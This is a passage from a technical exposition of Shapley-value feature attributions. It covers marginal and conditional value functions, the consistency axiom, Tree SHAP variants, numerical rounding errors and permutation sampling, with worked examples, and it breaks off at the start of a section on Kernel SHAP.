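Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish two functions, the model and the value function. A property of the model need not carry over to the value function. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, turn this into a two-step test. If a property carries over from the model to the value function, and the Shapley value preserves it from the value function to the attributions, then it carries over from the model to the attributions. They prove this for linearity, symmetry, local accuracy and the dummy property (a feature that the model ignores gets zero).

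Consistency is not on their list, but the same reasoning works. We first need a premise about the models alone. Write f(b, z) for the output when feature i has value b and the other features have values z. A natural way to say that feature i matters at least as much in f′ as in f is

$$f'(x_i, z) - f'(b, z) \;\ge\; f(x_i, z) - f(b, z) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } z.$$

The condition is that changing feature i from any other value to its value in x raises the output of f′ by at least as much as it raises the output of f, whatever the other features are. Changing the model from 2x₂ to 0.5x₁ meets this condition for feature 1.

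Under the marginal value function, feature i's contribution to a subset S is

$$E\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R) - f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\bigr],$$

where R is the set of remaining features. Each draw from the background data compares two inputs that differ only in feature i. The condition on the models covers every such pair, so it also covers their average, and no contribution falls. The axiom then ensures that the attribution doesn't fall either. The same argument works for a single baseline.

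Consistency does not carry over to the model when the value function is conditional. Adding feature i to the known features also changes the distribution of the features that are still unknown, so the contribution mixes the effect of feature i with the effects of the features correlated with it.

Even the marginal version fails if "matters more" is defined by slope. Under Sundararajan and Najmi's strong monotonicity condition, if two models' outputs never fall as feature i rises, and the first rises at least as steeply as the second at every point, then the size of i's attribution should be at least as large in the first model. Their counterexample has f₁ = √x + y and f₂ = x + y, where x is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability and is independent of y. At x = 2, the attribution of x is about 0.032 in f₁ but 0 in f₂, although f₂ is steeper in x everywhere. Because the features are independent,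 the conditional and marginal versions both produce this result.

The attribution is zero in f₂ because 2 is the average of x. Half the remaining background data lies below 2 and half above it, and a steeper model magnifies the differences in both directions. The SHAP axiom again holds, since x's contributions fell. With a single baseline, all the differences have the same sign, so a steeper model can only increase the attribution's magnitude.

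### Credit for features the model ignores

The conditional value function can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model y² and a second, unused feature x. Nearly all the data is split equally between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a tiny fraction at (5, 5), the input to explain. The average output is about 2.5 and the prediction is 25. Either feature alone is enough to identify the rare point, so each gets half of the difference, about 11.25. In a fairness audit, someone could mistake such an attribution for evidence that the model uses a protected attribute.

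They found the same thing in real data when they fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features such as age, body mass index and blood measurements. The fitted model didn't use seven of these features, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to all seven.

Correlation is only part of the explanation. To estimate the conditional expectation, they averaged the model's output over training patients who exactly matched the patient being explained on the known features. Blood measurements rarely repeat, and when all of a patient's values are unique, any one of them identifies the patient. All ten features then get equal credit, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would produce this result for every patient. Counting near matches as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on how close a match had to be.

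A synthetic example from Yeh and colleagues shows the estimation problem in isolation. The model outputs 10x₁ − 10x₂, a third feature is unused and independent of the others, and the input is (3, −3, 10). With the true distribution, feature 3 would get exactly zero credit. But 10 is such an unusual value that in limited data it appears to identify the input, so feature 3 gets credit. One estimator needed more than 10,000 data points to bring that credit close to zero. Another, which trains a second model to predict the output from partial inputs, still gave feature 3 more credit than the average for features 1 and 2 with 100,000 data points.

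Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional values fail linearity, but the failure depends on which features are listed for each model. In the same data, they treat y² as a function of y alone and x as a function of x alone. Feature y then gets 22.5 from y² and nothing from x, but 13.25 from their sum. If both features are listed for every model, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. The values always add up when the list is fixed, because a conditional expectation is linear in the model.

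So the example actually shows that removing an unused feature from the list changes the credit given to the others. This can't happen with the marginal value function. The same effect presumably also explains the large failures of linearity seen in a diabetes model made of two small trees, since each tree uses only a few of the features.

### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value of the single-baseline value function. Each v(S) is the model's output at a single input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from the baseline, so the axiom's premise is a condition on the model itself.

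They also give it a uniqueness theorem with axioms about the model, whereas Young's theorem has axioms about the value function. Baseline Shapley is the only method with these properties, apart from some technical conditions:

- **Linearity, symmetry and dummy**, all stated for the model's function.
- **Affine scale invariance.** Changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions alone.
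- **Demand monotonicity.** If the output never falls as feature i rises, then raising i's value in the input, with the rest fixed, must not lower i's attribution.

The list should also include local accuracy, which the theorem behind it assumes. Otherwise a method that halves every attribution would qualify too.

The proof uses research on cost sharing, where the features correspond to customers' demands and the model to the total cost. Affine scale invariance lets us move the baseline to zero and make every feature value non-negative. Linearity lets us write the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions. Each function defines a cost-sharing problem, and an existing theorem determines its solution.

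Demand monotonicity resembles consistency, but it compares two inputs to one model instead of two models at one input. Conditional values can violate it. For the model 100x + y, with (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally common, feature y gets about 16.1 at (1, 0) but about −7.9 at (1, 1), even though the model's output is higher at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 only occurs with x = 1, so y = 0 implies a high output.

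If we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, we get Integrated Gradients instead of Baseline Shapley. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Proportionality says that if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. The uniqueness theorem therefore supports Baseline Shapley only if we prefer demand monotonicity to proportionality.

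It also doesn't specify which baseline to use. For the model x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit equally and a baseline of (1, 0) gives it all to feature 2. Sundararajan and Najmi find this flexibility useful. To explain a refused loan, they suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that the credit goes only to things the applicant can change.

### The case for conditional values

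The conditional value function instead measures how much we learn about the model's output from a feature's value. It does this correctly in the equal-features example, where learning feature 1 moves the expected output by 1 in the first model and by 0.25 in the second.

Michiels and colleagues consider a model that outputs x₁, which is correlated with a second feature, x₂. Suppose x₁ is a previous conviction, x₂ is race, and the model predicts reoffending. They argue that a defendant who asks about racial bias should learn that all the credit goes to x₁. If x₁ is instead a high heart rate, x₂ is obesity, and the model predicts a heart attack, they think the patient's explanation should give obesity some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and therefore the predicted risk.

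The court example is convincing. The hospital example relies on obesity causing a high heart rate, but a conditional value would credit obesity just as much if the two only shared a common cause. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be better, but use correlations because causal knowledge is often unavailable. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues instead that values based purely on observed data can reflect spurious associations, and that causal information is the solution.

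Michiels and colleagues also split each conditional Shapley value into two parts. The direct part is the effect of setting feature i to its value without updating the other unknown features, and the dependent part is what the update adds. In the equal-features example, the drop comes from feature 1's dependent part, which falls from 0.5 to 0, while its direct part rises from 0 to 0.125. If the models meet the condition given earlier, the direct part can't fall, because it too averages over pairs of inputs that differ only in feature i. However, the direct parts alone don't satisfy local accuracy.

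*RelShap* (2026) works out a similar transfer for a linear model αx₁ + βx₂ in which x₁ determines x₂. Averaging over the features independently gives x₁ credit only for its own term. A value function that accounts for the dependency also gives x₁ half the credit for x₂'s term. Increasing β can therefore raise x₁'s attribution even when x₁'s own coefficient, α, stays the same.

The other argument for conditional values is that marginal ones depend on unrealistic inputs. To find the marginal value of feature 1 in the equal-features example, we need the model's output at (1, 0), which never occurs. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same output on every input that does occur, so they have the same conditional values, but marginal values give feature 1 an attribution of 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. We can't tell from the data whether those differences matter, and a model's behaviour on inputs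 unlike its training data may be close to arbitrary.

Attributions based on single-baseline or marginal values are also easy to manipulate. Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict income, with a deliberate bias by sex. They then fine-tuned it to reverse the effect of sex only on unrealistic inputs, keeping over 99% of its test predictions the same. The attribution for sex turned negative with both kinds of values. Some of the marginal contributions of sex had fallen, but on combinations of features that no real person has.

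Two estimates of conditional values fell less, but still by more than half. For one of them, the attack targeted the auxiliary model that estimates the value function, not the income model.

Yeh and colleagues' remedy is the Joint Baseline value function, which multiplies the single-baseline value by the probability density of the mixed input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

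Unrealistic inputs then have little effect, and the attribution for sex barely changed under the same attack. However, the attributions now add up to the change in the product of the model's output and the density, rather than the change in output alone. This value function also doesn't restore consistency at the level of the model. With a baseline of (0, 0), the mixed inputs in the equal-features example have zero probability, and feature 1 gets 0.5 for the first model and 0.125 for the second, the same as with conditional values.

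Conditional values don't solve every problem with correlated features either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated features have equal effects, even conditional SHAP can rank them in opposite orders for equally good models. Its experiment is weaker evidence because it used the SHAP package's interventional mode, which does not implement conditional SHAP exactly.

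### Scores based on guaranteed outputs

*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) offers a more radical critique that rejects both sides. It assumes independent features with all values equally likely, so the conditional and marginal versions coincide. Its main example is a small regression tree that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the tree outputs −0.5 when x₂ = 0 and 1.5 when x₂ = 1.

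For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees the prediction whatever the value of x₂. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. Feature 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 when added first and lowers it by 0.25 when added second, so the two effects cancel. Baseline Shapley has the same problem. If the model outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise, Baseline Shapley with a baseline of (0, 0) attributes 0 to feature 1 and the entire change in output to feature 2.

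Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to the value function, so they replace it and keep the Shapley formula. In their preferred replacement, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees that the prediction stays the same, and 0 otherwise. For the regression tree, feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets a score of 0. They prove that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

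For regression models, someone still has to decide how much an output must differ to count as changed. The example defines a tolerance of 0.5 but treats 1.5 as different from 1. If we apply that tolerance as defined, fixing either feature guarantees a similar output, and each gets half the credit.

The new scores satisfy the consistency axiom for their own value function, as all Shapley values do, but not for the model. Suppose a model changes from x₁ to x₁ + x₂, and the input is (1, 1). Feature 1 has the same effect in both models, but fixing feature 1 guarantees the output only in the first, so its score falls from 1 to 0.5. Someone comparing two versions of a model could easily misread this drop. Under the marginal value function, feature 1's score would stay the same.

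Their experiment used a milder fix, which replaces the model's output with a yes/no indicator of whether the prediction stays the same, then runs the ordinary SHAP tool on that indicator. They tested it on six small decision trees and counted the inputs for which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. This happened for 43 of 112 inputs when SHAP used the original output and for none when it used the indicator. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so the count of 43 is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. The milder fix also has no guarantee, since the same failures are known to occur for models with yes/no outputs.

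*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) repeats the argument with a three-feature classifier. Feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction but gets a Shapley value of 0, while an irrelevant feature gets −0.5. These examples count strongly against reading a Shapley value of zero as "this feature has no influence". They don't show that the values are wrong as averages of marginal contributions, which is all the consistency axiom concerns.

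### Reporting the value function

Most commonly used packages use the marginal version, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that it is now the default in recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP. Work on the conditional version continues. The second paper, for example, develops statistical inference for a conditional measure of a feature's importance across a whole dataset.

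Users may prefer the marginal logic too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a study in which analysts rated one variant as the clearest, even though it produces more impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal version. This variant draws every unknown feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the unknown features.

Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. They say marginal values suit debugging and questions about what the model would do if someone changed a feature, while conditional values suit questions about prediction under the observed data. They endorse Sundararajan and Najmi's recommendation that any paper presenting Shapley attributions name the version it computes.

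Whether an attribution is marginal or conditional determines what an auditor can conclude about the model. If a feature's marginal attribution falls, then for at least one background value and one setting of the other features, the feature now raises the output by less than it did. A conditional attribution can fall even if the model's use of the feature has not changed, because a change in how the model uses a correlated feature can also lower it.

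A label may not tell readers which case applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) correctly explains that the interventional version credits only features the model uses, but cites Aas and co-workers, well-known advocates of conditional values, as a source for it. Writing out the formula for v(S) avoids this confusion.

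## Exact algorithms: what an exact guarantee covers

A method has an exact guarantee of consistency if it outputs the exact Shapley values of its value function, because Shapley values are provably consistent. They are hard to compute exactly because the Shapley formula has so many terms.

Brute force computes v for all 2^M subsets of the M features. It works for any model, but is practical only with few features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 20 have about a million. If each v(S) is an average over 200 background samples, explaining one prediction with 20 features takes about 200 million runs of the model. Faster exact methods rely on the structure of a particular kind of model.

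### Linear models

For a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the Shapley values have a closed form. Under the marginal value function, learning feature i replaces its average with its actual value and leaves the other terms alone. All of its marginal contributions are therefore the same, and so is their average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[X_i]).$$

The conditional value function gives the same result if the features are independent, as Linear SHAP assumes, but the formula fails if they are correlated.

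The same argument works for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, where the attribution to feature $i$ is $f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(X_i)]$. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) extends this to explainable boosting machines, whose terms each use one or two features.

The guarantee applies only to the scale used in the calculation. Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the closed form gives attributions for the log-odds. On the probability scale, exact Shapley values are intractable in general, even with independent features, as Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuadraSHAP*. Consistency on one scale also doesn't imply consistency on the other. Suppose a feature raises the log-odds from 0 to 2 in one model and from 3 to 5.5 in another. Its contribution grows from 2 to 2.5 in log-odds but shrinks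 from 0.38 to 0.04 in probability.

Boosted-tree classifiers have the same complication. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, first checked whether attributions for an XGBoost model added up to its predicted probabilities. That test was invalid because the default attributions add up to the log-odds.

### Tree SHAP

A decision tree tests one feature at each split and outputs the value stored at the leaf that the input reaches. Tree SHAP, the main algorithm in TreeExplainer, computes exact Shapley values for such trees and for sums of them. Lundberg and colleagues introduced it in 2018.

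Its value function comes from a recursive walk down the tree, starting at the root:

1. At a leaf, return the leaf's value.
2. At a split on a known feature, follow the branch that the input takes.
3. At a split on an unknown feature, evaluate both branches and average the results, weighting each by its coverage (the number of training samples that reached it).

Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. If its tree splits on Fever first, the walk finds v(Cough) by averaging the two Fever branches. The no-fever branch returns 0. The fever branch leads to a split on Cough, which is known, and returns 80. Half the patients have a fever, so v(Cough) is 40.

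We could run this walk for every subset and put the results into the Shapley formula. Lundberg and colleagues give the running time as O(TLM·2^M), where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and M the number of features. The O notation describes how the running time grows, ignoring constant factors.

Tree SHAP gets the same answer by handling all the subsets at once. It goes down each tree a single time and works out how much each leaf adds to each feature's Shapley value. The leaf's contribution to v(S) is its value c multiplied by one factor for every feature on the path from the root. If feature j is known, the factor is o_j, which is 1 if the input passes all the path's tests on j and 0 otherwise. If j is unknown, the factor is z_j, the fraction of coverage that those tests let through. Adding feature i to the known features changes its factor from z_i to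 o_i, so the leaf adds

$$c\,(o_i - z_i)\sum_k W_k$$

to i's Shapley value. Here W_k covers the subsets that contain k of the other features on the path. It is the sum of their products of factors, multiplied by the Shapley weight for subsets of size k.

Shapley weights depend on the size of the subset, so the algorithm has to keep a separate total for each size. Two operations maintain these totals:

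- **EXTEND** adds a feature to the path. Each existing subset either leaves the feature out, in which case it keeps its size and picks up the factor z, or takes it in, grows by one and picks up the factor o. EXTEND also adjusts the Shapley weights for the longer path.
- **UNWIND** reverses an EXTEND. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds each feature in turn to get the totals for the others. It also unwinds a feature when the tree splits on it again, then extends the path with the combined factors.

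In model A, only the leaf with value 80 matters. Both symptoms have o = 1 and z = 1/2 there. To compute Cough's credit, we unwind Cough, which leaves only Fever. The empty subset has weight 1/2 and factor 1/2, giving 1/4, and the subset with Fever has weight 1/2 and factor 1, giving 1/2. These sum to 3/4, so Cough gets 80 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 30, which matches the full formula.

The algorithm doesn't need to track features that aren't on the path, because they never affect what the leaf contributes, and dropping a feature with no effect leaves the other Shapley values unchanged.

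If D is the maximum depth of any tree, each EXTEND or UNWIND takes at most about D steps, and each leaf needs up to D UNWINDs. The total running time is O(TLD²), which no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. The 2018 paper reports explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. Karczmarz and colleagues later computed the same values in O(TLD) time.

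Lundberg and colleagues also checked their open-source code against the brute-force calculation on thousands of random models and datasets with fewer than 15 features. This is good evidence that the code implements the bookkeeping correctly. But both calculations used the same recursive walk, so the check couldn't be used to judge whether the value function was sensible. The paths in those models also had at most 14 distinct features, which matters for rounding errors.

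### Independent Tree SHAP

The 2019 paper has a second exact algorithm, Independent Tree SHAP, which computes marginal Shapley values over R background samples. It runs once per sample, using that sample as the only baseline, and averages the results.

For one background sample, the algorithm traces the input and the sample down the tree together. When both take the same branch, the algorithm takes it too. When they diverge, it explores both branches, since the input's branch applies if the feature is known and the sample's branch applies if it is unknown. If a later split on the same path tests that feature again, the algorithm keeps using whichever value it chose earlier, the input's or the sample's.

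Suppose the path to a leaf with value c involves V such choices, and U of them follow the input's branch. The leaf then counts towards v(S) only if S contains those U features and none of the other V − U. It adds c·(U−1)!(V−U)!/V! to the attribution of each of the U features and subtracts c·U!(V−U−1)!/V! from that of each of the others. In model A with a baseline patient who has neither symptom, the leaf with value 80 has U = V = 2, so it adds 40 to each symptom's attribution.

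Each tree takes time proportional to its number of leaves, so the total is O(TRL). The paper's experiments used R = 200, and D² is 100 at depth 10, so neither algorithm is much faster than the other by this measure.

Lundberg and colleagues developed the second algorithm partly to explain non-linear functions of a tree model's output, such as its loss. Explaining these functions relies on an approximation, so the exact guarantee covers only the output itself.

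### Two trees, one function

The recursive walk in Tree SHAP is meant to estimate a conditional expectation, but its result depends on the order of the splits. This version is now usually called path-dependent Tree SHAP.

Suppose that fever and cough are correlated. Out of ten patients, four have both, four have neither, one has only a fever and one has only a cough. Two trees both compute model A's function, one splitting on Fever first and the other on Cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the value functions are:

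| Value function | None | Fever | Cough | Both | Fever's Shapley value | Cough's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, Fever first | 32 | 64 | 40 | 80 | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, Cough first | 32 | 40 | 64 | 80 | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal | 32 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 24 | 24 |
| Conditional | 32 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 24 | 24 |

The symptoms are interchangeable in the function and the data, but the one the tree tests first gets three times as much credit as the other. In the Fever-first tree, knowing that the patient has a fever raises the chance of a cough from 1/2 to 4/5, because the walk uses the coverage within the fever branch. Knowing about the cough leaves the chance of a fever at 1/2, because the walk has already averaged over Fever at the root. The value function therefore uses a conditional distribution when Fever is known and a marginal one when Cough is known.

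An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same values to any two models with the same outputs. Path-dependent Tree SHAP isn't, except in special cases such as independent features, where coverage averaging gives the marginal expectation.

Filom and colleagues show that this can affect the trees that training produces. In their example, two trees compute the same function of two features but give the features opposite rankings for 27% of the data. The two trees score nearly the same on standard measures of split quality, so a small change in the training data could determine which one the algorithm builds.

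Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that path-dependent values can fail to converge to the marginal Shapley values even with unlimited data. They call the method inconsistent in the statistical sense, so this isn't a violation of SHAP's consistency axiom.

Path-dependent Tree SHAP satisfies the axiom for its own value function. Fever's marginal contributions fall from 32 and 40 in the Fever-first tree to 8 and 16 in the Cough-first tree, so the axiom allows its attribution to fall. But the guarantee does not hold for the model itself. If the Cough-first tree outputs 160 instead of 80, Fever has twice as much effect on the output as in the original Fever-first tree, yet its attribution is lower, at 24 compared with 36.

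Sarpong and Commey's claim that TreeSHAP satisfies consistency is true of both versions, but only the marginal version also gives the model-level guarantee. Anyone comparing two versions of a tree model therefore needs to know which TreeSHAP version their software uses. In the SHAP package, the marginal version is called "interventional" (the default) and the path-dependent version is called "tree_path_dependent". XGBoost's own attributions are path-dependent, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes this version as the most widely used in practice.

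### A finite background set

The marginal version depends on the background set instead of the tree's structure. Cough's attribution in model A is 40 against a background patient with neither symptom, 80 against one with only a fever, and 0 against one who already has a cough. If fever and cough are again independent and the four types of patient are equally common, the average is 30. With a background of one or two patients, Independent Tree SHAP still gives the exact Shapley value for that background, but that value could be anywhere from 0 to 80.

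This error differs from the error of sampling feature orders, because a small background doesn't weaken the consistency guarantee as long as both models use the same one. Changing the background can look like a change in the model, as we saw earlier, and it can also make an attribution move in the opposite direction to a real change in the model. If the background is a single fever-only patient for model A and a single cough-only patient for model B, Cough's attribution drops from 80 to 0, even though model B relies on Cough more.

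Path-dependent values have a similar weakness because coverage counts come from the training data. If two versions of a model were trained on different data, their attributions effectively use different backgrounds unless someone recomputes the coverage on a shared dataset.

A larger background still helps if the attributions are meant to represent the whole population. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. They cite documentation for the SHAP package that recommends 100 to 1,000 samples, whereas Liu and colleagues report that the interventional version uses at most 100.

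Both teams offer ways to use more data. Liu and colleagues' FastPD algorithm processes the background data once and reuses the results for every prediction. Filom and colleagues' method is for CatBoost models, whose trees use the same test across each level. The leaf counts stored in these trees are enough to compute exact marginal values over the entire training set.

### Rounding errors in deep trees

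The guarantee also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round intermediate results. For deep trees, rounding errors can grow until the output is unrelated to the true Shapley values.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested each explainer's local accuracy by recording the largest gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions and base value. They classed gaps below 10⁻¹² as exact, gaps from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ as degraded, and larger gaps as broken. The models were five random forests that classified text using 5,000 features. One forest had a maximum depth of 20, and the other four reached depth 100.

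| Explainer | Largest gaps at depth 100 |
|---|---|
| SHAP package's Tree SHAP, and FastTreeSHAP (a faster variant) | about 10⁹ |
| shapiq (a package that also computes interactions) | about 10³⁰ |
| Linear TreeSHAP (a faster algorithm based on polynomials) | 10¹⁸⁶ to 10²⁷¹ |
| QuadraSHAP | at most 10⁻¹³ |

The forest with depth 20 was below the point where Tree SHAP breaks down. Linear TreeSHAP breaks down more easily. On synthetic data with ten features, its gap grew from about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for ensembles with ten leaves to about 10 for those with 10,000.

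Mohammadi and colleagues were testing their own method against its competitors, but other teams have found similar failures. Wettenstein and colleagues found that Tree SHAP became unstable beyond depth 32 on an image dataset. Karczmarz and colleagues built unbalanced trees in which errors dominate at a depth of about 50. They also found that different implementations could rank the top ten features differently for a model with trees of depth 4, so rounding may change a ranking well before the sums are visibly wrong.

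Wettenstein and colleagues trace the problem to cancellation. Tree SHAP computes each attribution by adding and subtracting terms that can be very large on long paths. These terms mostly cancel, but their rounding errors remain in the small result. For Linear TreeSHAP, Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, suspect that the cause is an operation that repeatedly divides out polynomial factors.

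All three teams behind these recent papers avoid the problem by writing the Shapley value as an integral. Suppose that each of the other features is known with probability p, independently of the rest. Feature i then has some expected marginal contribution, and averaging it over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. For the leaf with value 80 in model A, the calculation for Cough is

$$\phi_{\text{Cough}} = 40\int_0^1 \left(\frac{1-p}{2} + p\right)dp = 40 \times \frac{3}{4} = 30.$$

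For a leaf with d distinct features on its path, the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical integration method, computes the integral exactly from the integrand's values at ⌈d/2⌉ points. The terms in this calculation no longer grow and cancel in the same way.

Wettenstein and colleagues' version, which XGBoost has adopted, always uses eight points. It is exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features and approximate for paths with more, although they saw no practical improvement from using more points.

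The approximation preserves consistency and makes only local accuracy approximate. At each point, the calculation averages feature i's marginal contributions with non-negative weights, and the points and their weights are the same for every model. The eight-point rule therefore meets the non-negative-weights criterion and is consistent in exact arithmetic, however deep the trees are.

Mohammadi and colleagues apply the integral to other models that are sums of products, including a survival model with 396,065 features. Exact integration took about five minutes per patient. Allowing an error of up to 10⁻⁶ in each attribution reduced the time to 0.36 seconds. Their method chooses the number of points separately for each prediction, so the weights can differ between models. But if every attribution is within ε of its true value, a feature's attribution can fall by at most 2ε when its marginal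 contributions haven't fallen.

The same bound applies to ordinary rounding. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* measured a maximum gap of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ on the log-odds scale for its XGBoost model. This gap would count as degraded under Mohammadi and colleagues' thresholds, but it is negligible for most purposes. Rounding can still produce a tiny drop in a feature's attribution even when its marginal contributions haven't changed, so a comparison between models needs a tolerance.

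With a gap of 10⁹, at least one attribution must be badly wrong, and the consistency proof applies only to Shapley values. The gap isn't itself a violation of the consistency axiom, because it concerns only one model and the axiom compares two. A small gap doesn't prove that the attributions are right, since errors in different features can cancel in the sum. The check is still worth running on deep random forests. Boosted trees are usually much shallower, and CatBoost's documentation, for example, recommends depths of 6 to 10.

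## Sampling methods: a guarantee that holds only in the limit

The shortcuts that make exact algorithms fast for trees and linear models don't work for a neural network, or for a model we can only query. For these models we have to pick some subsets of the features, compute v for each and estimate the Shapley values from the results.

The two main sampling methods are permutation sampling, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over random orders, and Kernel SHAP, which fits a regression to sampled values of v. Both converge to the Shapley values, so both have the infinite-sample guarantee. But with finitely many samples, permutation sampling can be made to satisfy the consistency axiom exactly, while Kernel SHAP generally can't.

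### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value of feature i is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can be added, so we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, we add the features one at a time and record how much v changes when we add feature i. A single order requires M + 1 evaluations of v and gives one marginal contribution for every feature.

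The best-known early version is IME, by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which Lundberg and Lee call Shapley sampling values. Each draw consists of a random feature order and a random row of background data, which supplies values for the features that haven't been added yet. The model then runs twice, once with feature i's value from the input and once with its value from the background row. IME makes separate draws for each feature, so its estimates don't add up exactly to the change in output. If we instead use each order for all the features, local accuracy holds in every run, as it does for any fixed-order rule.

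Both versions are unbiased, meaning their estimates equal the Shapley values on average over many runs. The typical error of a single run is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

### How often a finite run breaks the axiom

With one random order for each of models A and B, the fever-and-cough models, Cough's attribution falls one time in four, as we saw earlier. We can extend the calculation to larger samples. Suppose we draw n random orders for each model, independently, and Cough comes second in K_A of the orders for A and K_B of the orders for B. Coming second instead of first adds 20 to Cough's contribution in either model, so the estimates are

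$$\hat\phi_A = 20 + \frac{20K_A}{n}, \qquad \hat\phi_B = 25 + \frac{20K_B}{n},$$

and Cough's attribution falls when K_A − K_B is more than n/4. Fever contributes 20 or 40 in both models, so its attribution should stay the same, but it falls whenever Fever comes second more often in the orders for A than in those for B.

| Orders per model | Cough's attribution falls | Fever's attribution falls | Typical change in Fever's attribution |
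|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 14 |
| 10 | 13% | 41% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.014% | 47% | 1.4 |

For Cough, violations soon become rare. With 100 orders per model, they happen about once in 7,000 comparisons.

For Fever, violations become more frequent as we add orders, approaching 50%. The two estimates have the same target, so either is equally likely to be the lower one, and they almost never tie. More sampling makes the drop smaller but doesn't prevent it. This matters when auditing a model update, which may leave many features' contributions unchanged. About half of those features will appear to lose credit, however large the sample.

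The infinite-sample guarantee therefore concerns the size of violations. In work on valuing training examples, *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) relaxes the Shapley value's fairness axioms so that they only need to hold approximately and with high probability. It shows that dividing the sampling budget unevenly among the examples can give a better guarantee.

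We can relax consistency in the same way. Let R be the difference between a feature's largest and smallest marginal contributions within a model, or an upper bound on it for both models. If none of the feature's contributions falls, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded random numbers, gives

$$P(\text{attribution falls by more than } \tau) \le e^{-n\tau^2/R^2}.$$

For Fever, R is 20. Under this bound, 74 orders per model are enough to keep the probability of a drop of more than 5 points below 1%. The same limit on the probability of a drop of more than 1 point requires 1,843 orders per model.

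### Using the same draws for both models

These violations occur because the estimates for the two models use different random samples of orders. If we use the same n orders for models A and B, then K_A = K_B, so Cough's estimate rises by exactly 5 and Fever's doesn't change. This holds even with a single order. The estimates could still be far from the Shapley values, but the comparison between the models is correct.

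The same approach works for any pair of models. For a fixed list of orders, permutation sampling weights each marginal contribution by the fraction of orders in which it occurs. These weights are non-negative and the same for both models, so the method meets the non-negative-weights criterion. If every v(S) is an average over the same background rows, the method can't violate the axiom for the value function that those rows define.

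IME pairs each order with a single background row, so its estimate for a feature can fall even when the feature's average contribution does not. Suppose an update lowers the contribution for one row and raises it by the same amount for another. If IME has paired the relevant order only with the first row, the estimate falls. However, IME with shared draws does satisfy the model-level version of consistency. Each draw compares two inputs that differ only in feature i, and the model-level condition covers every such pair, so the contribution measured in a draw cannot fall.

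The number of draws must also be the same for both models, which rules out versions that adapt their sampling to the model. For example, the version of IME that Lundberg and colleagues tested in 2019 first gives every feature a minimum number of samples, then allocates the rest to the features whose estimates vary most. Two models can then get different samples even if they start from the same list. The team also found that this rule could bias the estimates when the minimum was low.

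### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, treats the attributions as the coefficients of a linear model. The linear model predicts v(S) by adding up the attributions of the features in S, and the method looks for the attributions that predict best:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S \ne \varnothing, N} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

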